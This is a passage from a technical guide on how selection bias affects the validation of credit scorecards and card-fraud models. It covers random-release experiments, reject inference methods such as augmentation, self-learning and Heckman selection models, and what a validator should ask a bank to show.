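Selection also distorts test results, but most lenders can't measure by how much because they don't know how refused applicants would have repaid. In *Lean Models and Reject Inference*, Banasik and Crook used data from a lender that had deliberately accepted almost everyone who applied. They counted a borrower as bad if the lender transferred the account to debt recovery within 12 months.

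They built a model of acceptability on the lender's Scottish applicants and used it to sort 9,668 applicants from England and Wales. They then fitted repayment models with 26 variables as though the lender had accepted only the best fifth, the best two-fifths and so on. In the best fifth, 89% of borrowers repaid, compared with 45% in the worst fifth.

| Applicants used to build the model | Correct predictions for held-out applicants of the same kind | Correct predictions for all held-out applicants |
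|---|---|---|
| Best 20% | 87.91% | 69.09% |
| Best 40% | 83.63% | 69.89% |
| Best 60% | 80.30% | 72.25% |
| Best 80% | 76.30% | 73.15% |
| All | 74.39% | 74.39% |

A lender that accepted only the best fifth would have expected its model to be right 88% of the time, but it would have classified only 69% of all applicants correctly. Most of that gap arises because the full range of applicants is harder to classify. Even the model built on everyone was right only 74% of the time. The remaining 5.3 points come from building the model on the best fifth alone, though some of that loss may reflect the smaller sample of 1,289 records instead of 6,446.

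A rule that predicted "will repay" for everyone in the best fifth would have been right about 89% of the time, so 88% is not a good result.

The models' accuracy also fell short for different reasons. Banasik and Crook reset the cut-offs so that the predicted number of bad borrowers matched the true number among all applicants. This raised the accuracy of the model built on the best two-fifths from 69.89% to 73.00%, so most of its shortfall came from underestimating how many people would fail to repay. It raised the accuracy of the model built on the best fifth by less than a percentage point. That model ranked applicants less well, which changing the cut-off could not fix.

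Kozodoi and colleagues studied small loans that Monedo, a financial technology company, made in Spain. Among 39,579 borrowers accepted in the normal way, 39% went bad, meaning they fell behind on their payments for at least three months in a row. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those went bad. The 18,047 refused applications in the file appear to be only some of Monedo's refusals, because more than 100% of them would have had to go bad to bring the overall rate up to 66%. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, which would imply a bad rate of roughly 73% to 84% among those it refused. A validator should therefore check that a lender's file of refusals is complete before using it to describe the through-the-door population.

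Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that accepted the best-scoring applicants, refit its scorecard to their outcomes and repeated the process 500 times. The default rate among loans the scorecard would approve was about 1.4% when estimated from accepted borrowers, but about 21% when measured on a representative sample of applicants.

Selection can also make a scorecard look worse. Lenders often measure ranking by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. Suppose three groups of 1,000 applicants default at 2%, 10% and 40%, and the scorecard puts the groups in the right order. Its AUC is 0.79 for all 3,000 applicants, but only 0.68 if the lender accepts just the two safer groups, because excluding the riskiest group removes the easiest comparisons. A validator might then reject a scorecard that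 ranks applicants well.

Comparisons between groups of people can go wrong in the same way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented how accurate and fair lending models were for all applicants.

### How fraud systems lose outcomes

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a typical card fraud system in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*. A terminal checks the PIN and the available balance. Simple rules then block obviously suspicious payments, such as an online purchase from an unsecured website. After the remaining payments have gone through, a statistical model scores them and raises alerts about the riskiest. Investigators telephone the cardholders behind a small number of these alerts and record whether each payment was genuine.

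Nobody observes what would have happened to a payment that the system blocked. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that eBay's training data for one month contained about 2.06 million approved transactions with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones with unknown outcomes. The share of blocked transactions in this training set may differ from the share of payments eBay blocks overall.

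Some developers treat every blocked payment as fraud, so each new model inherits the old model's mistakes. Suppose the old model wrongly blocked 4,000 of 100,000 genuine payments, and the bank recorded those 4,000 as fraud. A new model flags them again, along with 4,800 of the other 96,000. The bank calculates a false-positive rate (the share of genuine payments flagged) of 4,800 out of 96,000, or 5%, but the true rate is 8,800 out of 100,000, or 8.8%. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a fraud system that reused its own past decisions in this way. Its operators would have believed that their false-positive rate was 5% when it was much higher.

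Leaving blocked payments out of the training data can also make a retrained model worse. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, describes a team that retrains its model a year after the first version went live. The new model uses the same amount of data, the same inputs and the same algorithm, but does much worse in validation. Manapat attributes this mainly to the first model, which had been blocking the payments it scored as most suspicious and so had kept them out of the new training data.

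Payments that go through also have incomplete labels. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and its investigators check 200 alerts and find 60 frauds. By evening, 30% of the payments with known outcomes are fraudulent, compared with 0.1% of all payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call this a form of sample selection bias, because the current model determines which payments investigators examine and therefore which recent examples the next model can be trained on.

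The bank learns of other frauds when a cardholder disputes a strange payment, which can lead to a chargeback (a forced refund from the merchant). The bank eventually assumes that any undisputed payment was genuine, so a fraud that both the investigators and the cardholder miss enters the training data as a good payment. Manapat allows 60 days for disputes to arrive. A model completed on 31 December is therefore tested on payments from October, which are already two months old when the model goes live.

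The investigators' labels are recent but cover only selected payments, while the later labels cover almost all payments but are out of date. In experiments on two sets of real card payments, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) found that handling the two kinds of label separately could substantially improve the precision of alerts (the share that turn out to be fraud).

Developers often discard most genuine payments, just as the invented lender's analysts discarded most repayers. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests fraud detectors on 16,140 payments that earlier controls had allowed, including 813 frauds. The researchers kept every confirmed fraud but only some of the genuine payments, so the sample's fraud rate of 5.04% is higher than the real rate, which company policy keeps confidential. This selection affects precision but not recall, the share of frauds that a detector catches.

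Suppose a detector catches 80% of the 813 frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. In the sample, it flags about 650 frauds and 153 genuine payments, so its precision is 81%. If the true fraud rate were 0.1%, there would be about 812,000 genuine payments for the same 813 frauds. The detector would wrongly flag about 8,100 genuine payments, and its precision would be 7%. A validator can make this correction if they know what fraction of genuine payments the developers kept and the developers chose those payments at random.

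Some fraud teams now train on blocked payments as well as approved ones. Qu and colleagues trained an automated blocking policy on both kinds of eBay transactions, using a newer model's risk scores in place of the missing outcomes. They compared it with a policy trained only on approved transactions, using data from April to July 2026. When both policies caught about 80% of fraud by value, the new policy's precision was 55.2%, 4.7 percentage points higher than the other's. Its precision was higher in all four months at that setting, but lower in three of them when both policies caught about 90%. Precision and recall can be calculated only from known outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show how well either policy judges payments that would always have been blocked.

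### When people respond to the model

Fraudsters try to avoid detection, so a new model can change the population it scores. Suppose a bank starts blocking online payments above £200 from certain shops, and thieves switch to purchases just below that amount. Out of a million payments, 200,000 were previously between £150 and £200, and 100 of these were fraudulent. If 1,000 frauds move into this range, its fraud rate rises from 0.05% to 0.55%, but its share of all payments rises only from 20% to 20.1%. The PSI barely changes because fraud is a small part of the total. This change in the fraud rate is concept shift, and the bank will see it clearly only after enough cardholders have disputed payments.

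Qu and colleagues report that when eBay's existing model caught about 80% of fraud by value, its precision fell from 61% in April 2026 to 19% in May. They attribute such swings to monthly changes in the mix of fraud. A few very large frauds could also have contributed, because Qu and colleagues weight each transaction by its value.

Comparing the development data with last month's payments tests whether the data resemble the population under the old controls. Payments under the new model have not happened yet, and they will depend partly on what the model blocks. Loan applicants can also respond to a model. If brokers learn which answers earn the most points, more applicants will give those answers without becoming any less likely to default.

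### Accepting or releasing some cases at random

A bank can recover missing outcomes directly by approving a small random share of the cases it would otherwise refuse. Because the bank sets the probability of approval, no unrecorded judgement affects which of these cases it observes.

In Manapat's example, a system handles a million payments and would normally block the 100,000 that score above 50. It releases 5% of these at random, and 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments turn out to be fraudulent. The model's precision is therefore 80%, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. Each released payment represents 20 high-scoring payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through normally. The model's recall is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or about 89%. Nobody could calculate this recall if the system blocked every high-scoring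 payment. Developers then give each released payment a weight of 20 when they train the next model.

Releasing the same share at every score is wasteful, because a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, while one with a score of 51 could easily be genuine. Manapat suggests releasing many payments just above the cut-off and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the top. The system must record each payment's probability of release, because the payment's weight is one divided by that probability. Estimates for the highest scores would be very uncertain, because a single genuine payment released with a probability of one in 1,000 would count as 1,000 wrongly blocked payments.

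The invented lender could use the same method on the 600 applicants its underwriter refused. If it accepted 5% of them at random, it would make 30 extra loans and expect eight defaults. Multiplying these by 20 gives 160 defaults, and adding the 40 among the applicants the underwriter accepted gives the correct default rate of 20%. But with only 30 extra loans, the standard error of that estimate would be about five percentage points, so the lender would need to combine results from several score bands or years to get a reliable figure. It would also have to stop staff from removing the worst-looking applicants from the random group, because that would reintroduce selection bias.

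The eight defaults would cost about £16,000, less the interest from the 22 borrowers who repaid. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls such a random sample very costly because the lender has to include people it considers high-risk. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans went bad. For their profit calculations, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375, based on US data. At that size, the bad loans would have totaled nearly $490,000 in principal, although Monedo may have recovered some of it.

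These experiments can also harm borrowers and merchants. A borrower who defaults has a debt and a damaged credit record because of an experiment they probably did not know about. When a cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment, the merchant normally loses the money, so a payment company that deliberately releases suspicious payments should decide in advance whether to compensate merchants. Smaller experimental loans would limit the harm to borrowers, but people who can repay £500 may not be able to repay £5,000. On the other hand, the lender's experiment would give loans to 22 people who could repay them but whom it would otherwise have refused.

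The law may restrict whom a bank can include in a random sample. A lender that must legally check that borrowers can afford their repayments cannot waive the check for the sample, so it can randomise only among applicants who pass. A bank also should not release a payment on a card that its owner has reported stolen. These exclusions matter less than they may seem to, because a scorecard does not need to judge people whom the lender could never lawfully accept, so the lender can leave them out of the target population.

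A lender can get some of the same information from differences between underwriters, without making deliberately risky loans. Rambachan and colleagues note that researchers can use the random assignment of cases to decision-makers. Suppose the lender randomly assigns applicants in the same score band to two underwriters, each of whom sees 1,000. The strict one accepts 400, of whom 40 default, and the lenient one accepts 700, of whom 105 default. From the strict underwriter's results, the lender can tell only that the band's default rate is between 4% and 64%. The lenient underwriter's results narrow that range to between 10.5% and 40.5%, but the lender still can't tell how many of the 300 applicants the lenient underwriter refused would have repaid.

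## How reject inference fills in missing outcomes and how well it works

A lender that won't accept applicants at random can instead use reject inference: it estimates how the people it refused would have repaid, and uses the estimates to build its next scorecard. The aim is to make a sample of accepted borrowers more representative of the through-the-door population. Every version of the method relies on some assumption about people whose outcomes nobody saw.

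### Several answers from one table of applicants

Suppose the invented lender sorts 3,000 applicants into three equal score bands. Its underwriters make the final decisions, so some people in every band get loans and some don't.

| Score band | Applicants | Accepted | Defaults among the accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000 | 900 | 18 (2%) | 100 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 500 | 50 (10%) | 500 |
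| Risky | 1,000 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 900 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1,500 | 98 (6.5%) | 1,500 |

The crudest method records every refused applicant as a defaulter. This raises the safe band's default rate from 2% to 11.8%, because the underwriters turned down 100 people in it. A scorecard fitted to these records partly predicts refusal instead of default, so it reproduces the underwriters' past mistakes.

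Augmentation, or reweighting, uses only the accepted borrowers but gives some of them more weight than others. Crook and Banasik, in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst fits a model that predicts acceptance, groups applicants by their predicted chance of being accepted, and weights each accepted borrower by the number of applicants in the group divided by the number accepted. If the three score bands serve as the groups, the weights are 1.11, 2 and 10, and the 98 observed defaults become 420, or 14% of all applicants. The method assumes that accepted and refused applicants in the same group would default at the same rate. It also relies heavily on 100 people in the risky band, which reduces the effective sample size from 1,500 to about 690.

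In extrapolation, the analyst fits a scorecard to the accepted loans, uses it to classify each refused applicant as good or bad, and refits it to everyone. Crook and Banasik set the cut-off so that the predicted number of bad borrowers in the accepted sample matches the actual number. In this example, 98 accepted borrowers defaulted and the risky band holds 100, so classifying everyone in that band as bad comes close to a match. This labels all 900 refused applicants in the band as bad and the other 600 as good. The bands keep the same order of risk, but people with a 30% risk of default are now treated as certain to default.

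Parcelling avoids this by labelling only a share of each band as bad. The analyst picks the share, often a multiple of the accepted borrowers' default rate, because refused applicants are probably riskier. The overall default rate is 14% with a multiple of one, 24.7% with a multiple of two and 35.5% with a multiple of three. The lender can't determine from its records which multiple is right.

Fuzzy augmentation enters each refused applicant twice, once as a defaulter and once as a good payer, and weights each entry by the predicted chance of that outcome. A refused applicant in the middle band counts as 0.1 of a defaulter and 0.9 of a good payer.

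| Method | Safe | Middle | Risky | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every refusal as a default | 11.8% | 55% | 93% | 53.3% |
| Augmentation | 2% | 10% | 30% | 14.0% |
| Extrapolation with a cut-off | 1.8% | 5% | 93% | 33.3% |
| Parcelling at twice the accepted rate | 2.2% | 15% | 57% | 24.7% |
| Fuzzy augmentation | 2% | 10% | 30% | 14.0% |

With logistic regression, the standard technique for scorecards, fuzzy augmentation leaves the coefficients unchanged if the weights come from the scorecard itself. The regression picks coefficients so that the gaps between outcomes and predicted PDs, multiplied by each input, sum to zero. The old coefficients already meet this condition for the accepted borrowers. They also meet it for the refused applicants, because the weighted average outcome of each applicant's two records equals the PD that the old scorecard predicted. However, software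 that treats the 1,500 refused applicants as real observations will report standard errors that are too small.

The names of these methods vary between papers. Kozodoi and colleagues call the extrapolation described above hard cutoff augmentation, while Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, call it parceling.

### Self-learning and outcomes from other lenders

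Self-learning labels refused applicants a few at a time, starting with those about whom the model is most confident. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* adapts it to lending:

1. Remove the refused applicants who least resemble accepted borrowers, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who resemble them most, because they add little.
2. Fit a simple logistic regression to the accepted loans and predict a PD for each remaining refused applicant.
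3. Label those with the lowest PDs good and those with the highest PDs bad. The analyst can label more bad cases than good ones, since refused applicants are likely to be riskier.
4. Add the newly labelled applicants to the data, refit the regression and repeat, keeping the first round's PD thresholds, until no one is left beyond them.
5. Fit the final scorecard, a more powerful model made of many decision trees, to the enlarged data.

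The paper uses a simple model for labelling because its probabilities were better calibrated than the tree model's. The danger is that a wrong label in one round becomes training data for the next.

A bank can buy outcomes from a credit bureau, which collects repayment records from many lenders. This adds real information, because the bureau may have a record of how someone the bank refused repaid another lender. The bank must assume that the person would have repaid its own loan in the same way, although the other loan may have been smaller or more expensive. Applicants whom every lender refused still have no outcome, and they are probably the riskiest. Crook and Banasik report that Ash and Meester tried this in 2002 on business leases. At every approval rate, their estimate of the share of bad cases was considerably closer to the truth than an estimate from accepted cases alone. Mancisidor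 and colleagues caution that some lenders can't afford or obtain such data.

### Hand and Henley's objection

David Hand and William Henley asked in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) whether methods that use only the lender's own records could succeed. The difficulty shows up when the default risk for a given input is split by the lender's decision, with a = 1 for acceptance and a = 0 for refusal:

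P(y = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x, a = 1) × P(a = 1 | x) + P(y = 1 | x, a = 0) × P(a = 0 | x)

The lender can measure every term on the right except P(y = 1 | x, a = 0), the default risk of refused applicants. In the middle band, the overall default rate is 10% × 0.5 plus an unknown rate × 0.5. The overall rate is therefore 10% if the unknown rate is 10%, and 30% if the unknown rate is 50%. The lender's records are identical in both cases, and data on more applicants would only make the estimates of the known terms more precise.

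Hand and Henley concluded that the distribution of refused applicants' characteristics can't help predict default without additional assumptions. A lender can see from the application forms how many refused applicants are self-employed or have low incomes, but not how often such people would have defaulted.

According to Crook and Banasik, augmentation is safe only if the new scorecard includes every input that both affected past acceptances and predicts default. If it leaves one out, weighting fails for the same reason it did with the underwriter's unrecorded telephone calls.

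Augmentation gives the wrong answer if its assumption is false, and it is unnecessary if the assumption is true and the model has the right mathematical form, because an ordinary logistic regression on accepted loans then already estimates the right risks. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, find that augmentation may still help when the assumption is true but the model's form is wrong. For example, a relationship may look straight among good applicants but bend among riskier ones. Giving marginal borrowers extra weight may then improve a straight-line model where lending decisions are close, but it makes the estimate less precise.

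Some researchers accept the objection and add an assumption about how applicants' characteristics are distributed. If the incomes of defaulters follow one bell curve and those of good payers another, the incomes of all applicants are a blend of the two curves. The shape of the blend helps show how many people belong to each curve, so refused applicants' forms become useful. Mancisidor and colleagues build on this idea with neural networks that sum over both possible outcomes for each refused applicant, and they report better predictions than with older methods. But they acknowledge that the true distributions are generally unknown. If defaulters consist of two distinct groups, a model that assumes one curve for them may get the proportion of defaulters wrong.

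Kozodoi and colleagues reply on practical grounds that a lender wants accurate predictions rather than unbiased coefficients, so a method that removes a little bias without adding much noise may be worth using even if it can't recover the truth. In their experiments, small reductions in bias sometimes improved predictions considerably, while attempts to remove all of it made them worse. Because this claim is empirical, testing it requires outcomes from applicants the lender would normally refuse.

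### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to correct for unrecorded information in the 1970s. His model describes the lender's decision and the borrower's outcome together:

- a* = x₂·β₂ + ε₂, and the lender accepts if a* ≥ 0
- d* = x₁·β₁ + ε₁, and the borrower defaults if d* ≥ 0

x₂ contains the inputs that predict acceptance, x₁ contains those that predict default, and β₂ and β₁ are their coefficients. ε₂ and ε₁ represent everything else that affects acceptance and default. Under the model's assumptions, they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If underwriters favour people who are safer than their application forms suggest, ρ is negative.

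Heckman's original version suits a continuous outcome y, such as the share of a debt that the lender loses. Among accepted cases, its average is

E(y | x, a = 1) = x₁·β₁ + ρσ × λ(x₂·β₂), with λ(u) = φ(u) / Φ(u)

where σ is the standard deviation of ε₁, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at u and Φ is the area to its left. The quantity λ is known as the inverse Mills ratio. It equals the average of ε₂ among accepted applicants with a given predicted chance of acceptance, so it is 0.20 for people who had a 90% chance and 1.75 for people who had a 10% chance. Someone accepted against the odds probably had something unrecorded in their favour. The analyst first fits the acceptance equation, then calculates λ for each accepted case and includes it as an extra input when fitting the outcome equation.

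Default is a yes-or-no outcome, so credit analysts use the bivariate probit version that Meng and Schmidt published in 1985. It gives each applicant one of three probabilities:

- accepted and defaulted: Φ₂(x₁·β₁, x₂·β₂; ρ)
- accepted and repaid: Φ(x₂·β₂) − Φ₂(x₁·β₁, x₂·β₂; ρ)
- refused: 1 − Φ(x₂·β₂)

where Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ both fall below the given values. The analyst finds the coefficients and the ρ that make the observed records most likely. The PD for any applicant, accepted or refused, is then Φ(x₁·β₁).

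### Why the model needs a variable that affects only acceptance

The underwriter accepted 400 of 1,000 applicants in one score band, and 40 of those 400 defaulted. The model fits these figures perfectly with ρ = 0 and a default rate of 10% for the whole band, but it fits them equally well with ρ = −0.38 and a rate of 20%. The lender cannot tell which rate is correct because it has only two observed proportions from which to estimate three unknowns.

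The lenient underwriter accepted 700 of another 1,000 applicants from the same band, and 105 of them defaulted. The lender assigned applicants at random, so the underwriter affects acceptance but not the risk of default on a given loan. With both underwriters, there are four observed proportions and four unknowns: an acceptance level for each underwriter, one default rate and one correlation. Solving for these gives a default rate of about 22% and a ρ of about −0.44.

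Without the model, we could conclude from the same figures only that the rate lay between 10.5% and 40.5%. The model's estimate of 22% is more precise because of its assumptions, which include a normal distribution and underwriters who use the same information and differ only in strictness. If only the strict underwriter telephones employers, the correlation differs between underwriters and the 22% is unreliable.

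When the same inputs predict both acceptance and default, only λ's curvature distinguishes it from the ordinary effect of the inputs, and λ is almost straight in the middle range. As the chance of acceptance rises from 31% to 69%, λ falls from 1.14 to 0.51, and at the midpoint it is 0.80, compared with 0.83 on a straight line. Banasik and Crook therefore call variables that affect only acceptance a vital feature of the method. These variables must actually have no effect on repayment, or the model will count that effect as selection.

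Such variables are hard to find because a lender that wants to be repaid has little reason to use information unrelated to repayment. Random assignment to underwriters is one source. A monthly lending limit might be another, if it forces the bank to refuse people in some months whom it would accept in others, and the kinds of people who apply don't change from month to month.

### The opposite kind of variable

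A shadow variable predicts repayment but does not separately affect acceptance. Suppose in one score band of 1,000 applicants, half own their homes and half rent, and underwriters do not consider housing.

| | Applicants | Accepted and repaid | Accepted and defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 500 | 225 | 10 |
| Renters | 500 | 175 | 30 |

Let each accepted good payer represent g applicants and each accepted defaulter represent b. The weighted records must add up to the known numbers of owners and renters, so 225g + 10b = 500 and 175g + 30b = 500, which gives g = 2 and b = 5. The 40 defaulters therefore represent 200 of the 1,000 applicants, a default rate of 20%. Augmentation by housing type would have given 9.4%. But if owners and renters defaulted at nearly the same rate, the two equations would be almost identical, and one or two extra defaults could greatly change the estimated default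 rate.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, checked for this weakness in a 2013 study he co-authored. The study used data from a German bank that had received 9,780 credit applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. Its shadow variable was the number of months at the current address, chosen because it had no detectable effect on acceptance. Bücker found that it had almost no connection with repayment either, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10.

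None of the bank's other characteristics would have worked. Of the 13, four showed no significant effect on acceptance, but the strongest predictor of repayment among those four reached only 3.0. The credit bureau score reached 16.8, but it was also one of the three strongest influences on acceptance. Bücker also found no usable variable among six characteristics in 1.84 million applications to the US lender Lending Club.

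He gives a mathematical reason. If a lender accepts people according to a score designed to predict default, any characteristic that improves the score also affects acceptance. A characteristic can help predict default without affecting acceptance only if it matters in a way the score can't represent. For example, a scorecard that adds a fixed number of points per year of age can't reflect higher risk among both the youngest and oldest applicants. But to use such a pattern, an analyst would already have to know something about it, and nobody has seen how the refused applicants would have repaid.

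The original study's estimates are also more uncertain than its standard errors suggested. At the study's estimated values, the weighted sample carried about as much information as 154 of the 9,780 applicants. Under Bücker's approximate 95% range, a good risk's odds of acceptance could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 630,000 times those of an otherwise identical bad risk.

Bücker then assumed only a limit on how much hidden information could influence acceptance. Among 5,908 existing customers, nine scorecard coefficients were statistically significant in the accepted loans. When he allowed a good applicant to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad applicant with the same recorded details, only one coefficient, for the worst credit bureau class, kept its sign with 95% confidence. Three of the nine did not keep theirs even when he assumed no hidden influence, because the accepted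 loans are an uncertain guide to all applicants.

### Tests on a lender that accepted almost everyone

Crook and Banasik also tested reject inference on the lender that had accepted almost everyone. Its data covered 12,208 people who applied in 1997 and identified the roughly two-thirds whom the lender would normally have accepted.

They first used the lender's own classification. A scorecard built only on acceptable applicants had an AUC of 0.7818 when tested on all kinds of applicant, and one built on everyone had an AUC of 0.7837. Knowing every refused applicant's outcome would therefore have raised the AUC by only 0.002. Augmentation lowered the AUC to 0.7765.

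A stricter lender has more to gain, so they also simulated lenders that accept only the best fifth of applicants, the best two-fifths and so on. The table gives the AUCs from Banasik and Crook's 2007 version of this experiment, all measured on 3,222 held-out applicants from the full range of quality. A scorecard built on all applicants reached 0.8049.

| Applicants accepted | No reject inference | Augmentation | Bivariate probit | Both methods together |
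|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 20% | 0.7821 | 0.7362 | 0.7844 | 0.7502 |
| Best 40% | 0.7932 | 0.7083 | 0.7935 | 0.7001 |
| Best 60% | 0.8009 | 0.7808 | 0.8010 | 0.7830 |
| Best 80% | 0.8039 | 0.8027 | 0.8039 | 0.8025 |

Augmentation did the most harm where a strict lender would most want help. When the lender accepted the best fifth, 37 of its 1,289 borrowers had such low predicted chances of acceptance that augmentation used them to represent 4,641 applicants, about 125 each. Only six of the 37 were bad. Weighting each group up to its full size gives an overall bad rate of about 15%, compared with 11% among accepted borrowers and a true rate of 33% among all applicants. The 37 had all scored in the top fifth for reasons that the acceptance model missed, so they represented the other applicants poorly.

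The bivariate probit hardly changed the results, for a different reason. Its estimates of ρ ranged from −0.01 to −0.10, and none was significantly different from zero. Banasik and Crook explain that the method improves on a single equation only when unrecorded information influenced acceptance and also affects default. Their simulated lender accepted people by score alone, so the model had little to correct. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a bank whose staff often override its scorecard.

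Combining the methods could be much worse. For the best fifth, the combined model estimated ρ at −0.99 and, with its own cut-off, classified 56.8% of applicants correctly, whereas predicting that everyone would repay would have been right for 66.6%.

Extrapolation raised or lowered the share of correct predictions by less than half a percentage point, and Crook and Banasik call it both useless and harmless.

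Knowing the overall bad rate would have helped. In the 2007 experiment, a scorecard built on the best fifth of applicants classified 70.20% of all applicants correctly, 3.48 percentage points below one built on everyone. Resetting the cut-off to match the true number of bad applicants recovered 2.36 of those points. When Crook and Banasik coded the inputs as yes-or-no variables, resetting the cut-off for the same group recovered 1.49 points, so the size of the benefit depends partly on how the analyst builds the model. A modest random sample may be enough to estimate the overall bad rate, even when it is far too small to build a scorecard.

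These results are influential in the field because there are few alternatives. Mancisidor and colleagues list 19 earlier studies of reject inference, four of which use this data set.

### Tests on loans granted without scoring

*Shallow Self-Learning* used the 1,967 loans that Monedo granted at random for a second test. It compared its method with six others, using the same type of final scorecard for each. The last column shows the share of good payers among the 30% of applicants whom each scorecard rated safest.

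| Method | AUC on accepted borrowers | AUC on random loans | Good payers among the safest 30% of random loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.730 | 0.801 | 79.4% |
| Count every refusal as a default | 0.733 | 0.680 | 72.5% |
| Extrapolation with a cut-off | 0.730 | 0.799 | 77.5% |
| Parcelling | 0.728 | 0.804 | 78.5% |
| Ordinary self-learning | 0.730 | 0.806 | 79.3% |
| Shallow self-learning | 0.736 | 0.807 | 80.0% |

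The seventh method labels a refused applicant only if several models agree, yet its AUC on the random loans was just 0.717.

A bank that tested these scorecards only on accepted borrowers would have thought that counting every refusal as a default was an improvement, but it was by far the worst choice on the random loans. Parcelling had the lowest AUC on accepted borrowers but a higher AUC than "ignore" on the random loans. Across 28 versions of self-learning, the AUC rankings on accepted borrowers and on random loans were practically uncorrelated.

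Shallow self-learning performed best on every measure, but only slightly better than ignoring refused applicants. The improvement would prevent about 60 defaults per 10,000 accepted loans. The paper values this at up to $1.13 million, using an average US personal loan of $17,100. At the $375 average that Kozodoi and colleagues later assumed for this kind of lending, the 60 loans would total $22,500. The paper calls the gain statistically significant, but its tests appear to treat repeated resamples of the same 1,967 loans as separate evidence, which exaggerates the certainty.

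The paper also proposes a measure for lenders that have no random loans, called kickout. The lender takes held-out borrowers whose outcomes it knows and finds which of them the original scorecard would accept. It then adds refused applicants to the pool and lets the new scorecard choose, at the same acceptance rate. Some of the original choices lose their places, and

kickout = [K_B / p − K_G / (1 − p)] ÷ (S_B / p)

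where K_B and K_G are the numbers of bad and good borrowers who lose their places, S_B is the number of bad borrowers the original scorecard accepted, and p is their share of everyone it accepted. Suppose it accepted 1,000 borrowers, 200 of them bad, and the new scorecard drops 40 bad and 60 good ones. Kickout is then (200 − 75) ÷ 1,000, or 0.125. Dropping 20 bad and 80 good ones, as random replacement would on average, gives zero.

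Kickout had a correlation of 0.41 with performance on the random loans, which is much better than no correlation. But it doesn't directly measure the risk of the refused applicants who take the vacant places. Using it means assuming that they are riskier on average than accepted borrowers, and the evidence for it comes from versions of one method on one lender's data.

### Using estimates to test a scorecard

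Kozodoi and colleagues later extended self-learning and concluded that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a scorecard. They found similar estimates more promising for testing a scorecard.

Their method starts with a prior, an assumed probability of default for each refused applicant. A computer uses the prior to draw a random outcome for each refused applicant, adds these applicants to the accepted borrowers, and calculates the scorecard's accuracy on the whole group. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Suppose the invented lender is deciding whether to accept everyone in its middle band. The accepted loans in that band have a default rate of 10%. If the prior for refused applicants is 20%, the band's default rate will average 15% across draws, which may be enough to change the decision.

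In their experiments, choosing acceptance rates this way raised profit by about 8%. Hand and Henley's objection still applies, because the prior is an assumption that the lender can't check using data on accepted loans. But the lender can openly vary the prior and see when its decision changes, whereas invented outcomes in the training data are hard to trace once the scorecard is finished.

Bücker cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, which found that reject inference can mislead a lender that retrains its model repeatedly, by raising accuracy while recall collapses. This can happen if most cases belong to one class and the model increasingly predicts that class.

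*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses from their bank statements, applied its scorecard to applicants the lender had refused, and none scored in the low-risk category. The paper takes this as evidence that the refusals reflected genuine risk and that the scorecard will work for new kinds of applicant. But this only compares the scorecard's predictions with the lender's, and the two would agree just as well if both overestimated the risk of some type of business.

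### What a validator should ask for

A validator can begin by asking the bank to state in one sentence what it assumes about refused applicants, such as "Within each score band, they would have defaulted at twice the accepted rate." The name of a method doesn't give others an assumption to challenge, especially when analysts use the same name for different things. The bank should then show how the scorecard and the cut-off change if the multiple is one or three instead of two.

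The bank next needs to establish what past decision-makers knew. If a computer applied a fixed rule to inputs that the new scorecard also uses, the bank may need reject inference only for applicants below the old cut-off, because it has no comparable borrowers for them. If underwriters often overrode the score, methods that assume accepted and rejected applicants with the same score are equally risky will probably be too optimistic about the rejected ones.

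For augmentation, the validator needs the largest weights, the effective sample size and the number of accepted borrowers who stand in for most of the refused applicants. If Banasik and Crook's simulated lender had been real, it could have calculated the figure of 37 borrowers for 4,641 applicants before anyone knew an outcome. For a selection model, the bank should name the variable that affects only acceptance and explain how it entered the lending process. An estimate of ρ close to −1 or 1, or a very wide confidence interval, is a warning sign. A bank that uses bureau outcomes should report what share of refused applicants it could match, and whether the other lenders' loans and definitions of default were similar to its own.

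The bank should always build a second scorecard without reject inference and list the applicants on whom the two disagree. The choice between them matters little in practice if there are few such applicants. But if there are many, better results on held-out accepted borrowers don't justify using reject inference, and the bank needs outcomes for some people it would normally refuse. It can get these from random acceptances, other lenders or differences between underwriters.

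The bank also needs to label inferred defaults separately in its files. Because they are estimates rather than observations, it should not count them towards the size of the development sample or include them in the long-run average default rate used to calculate capital requirements.

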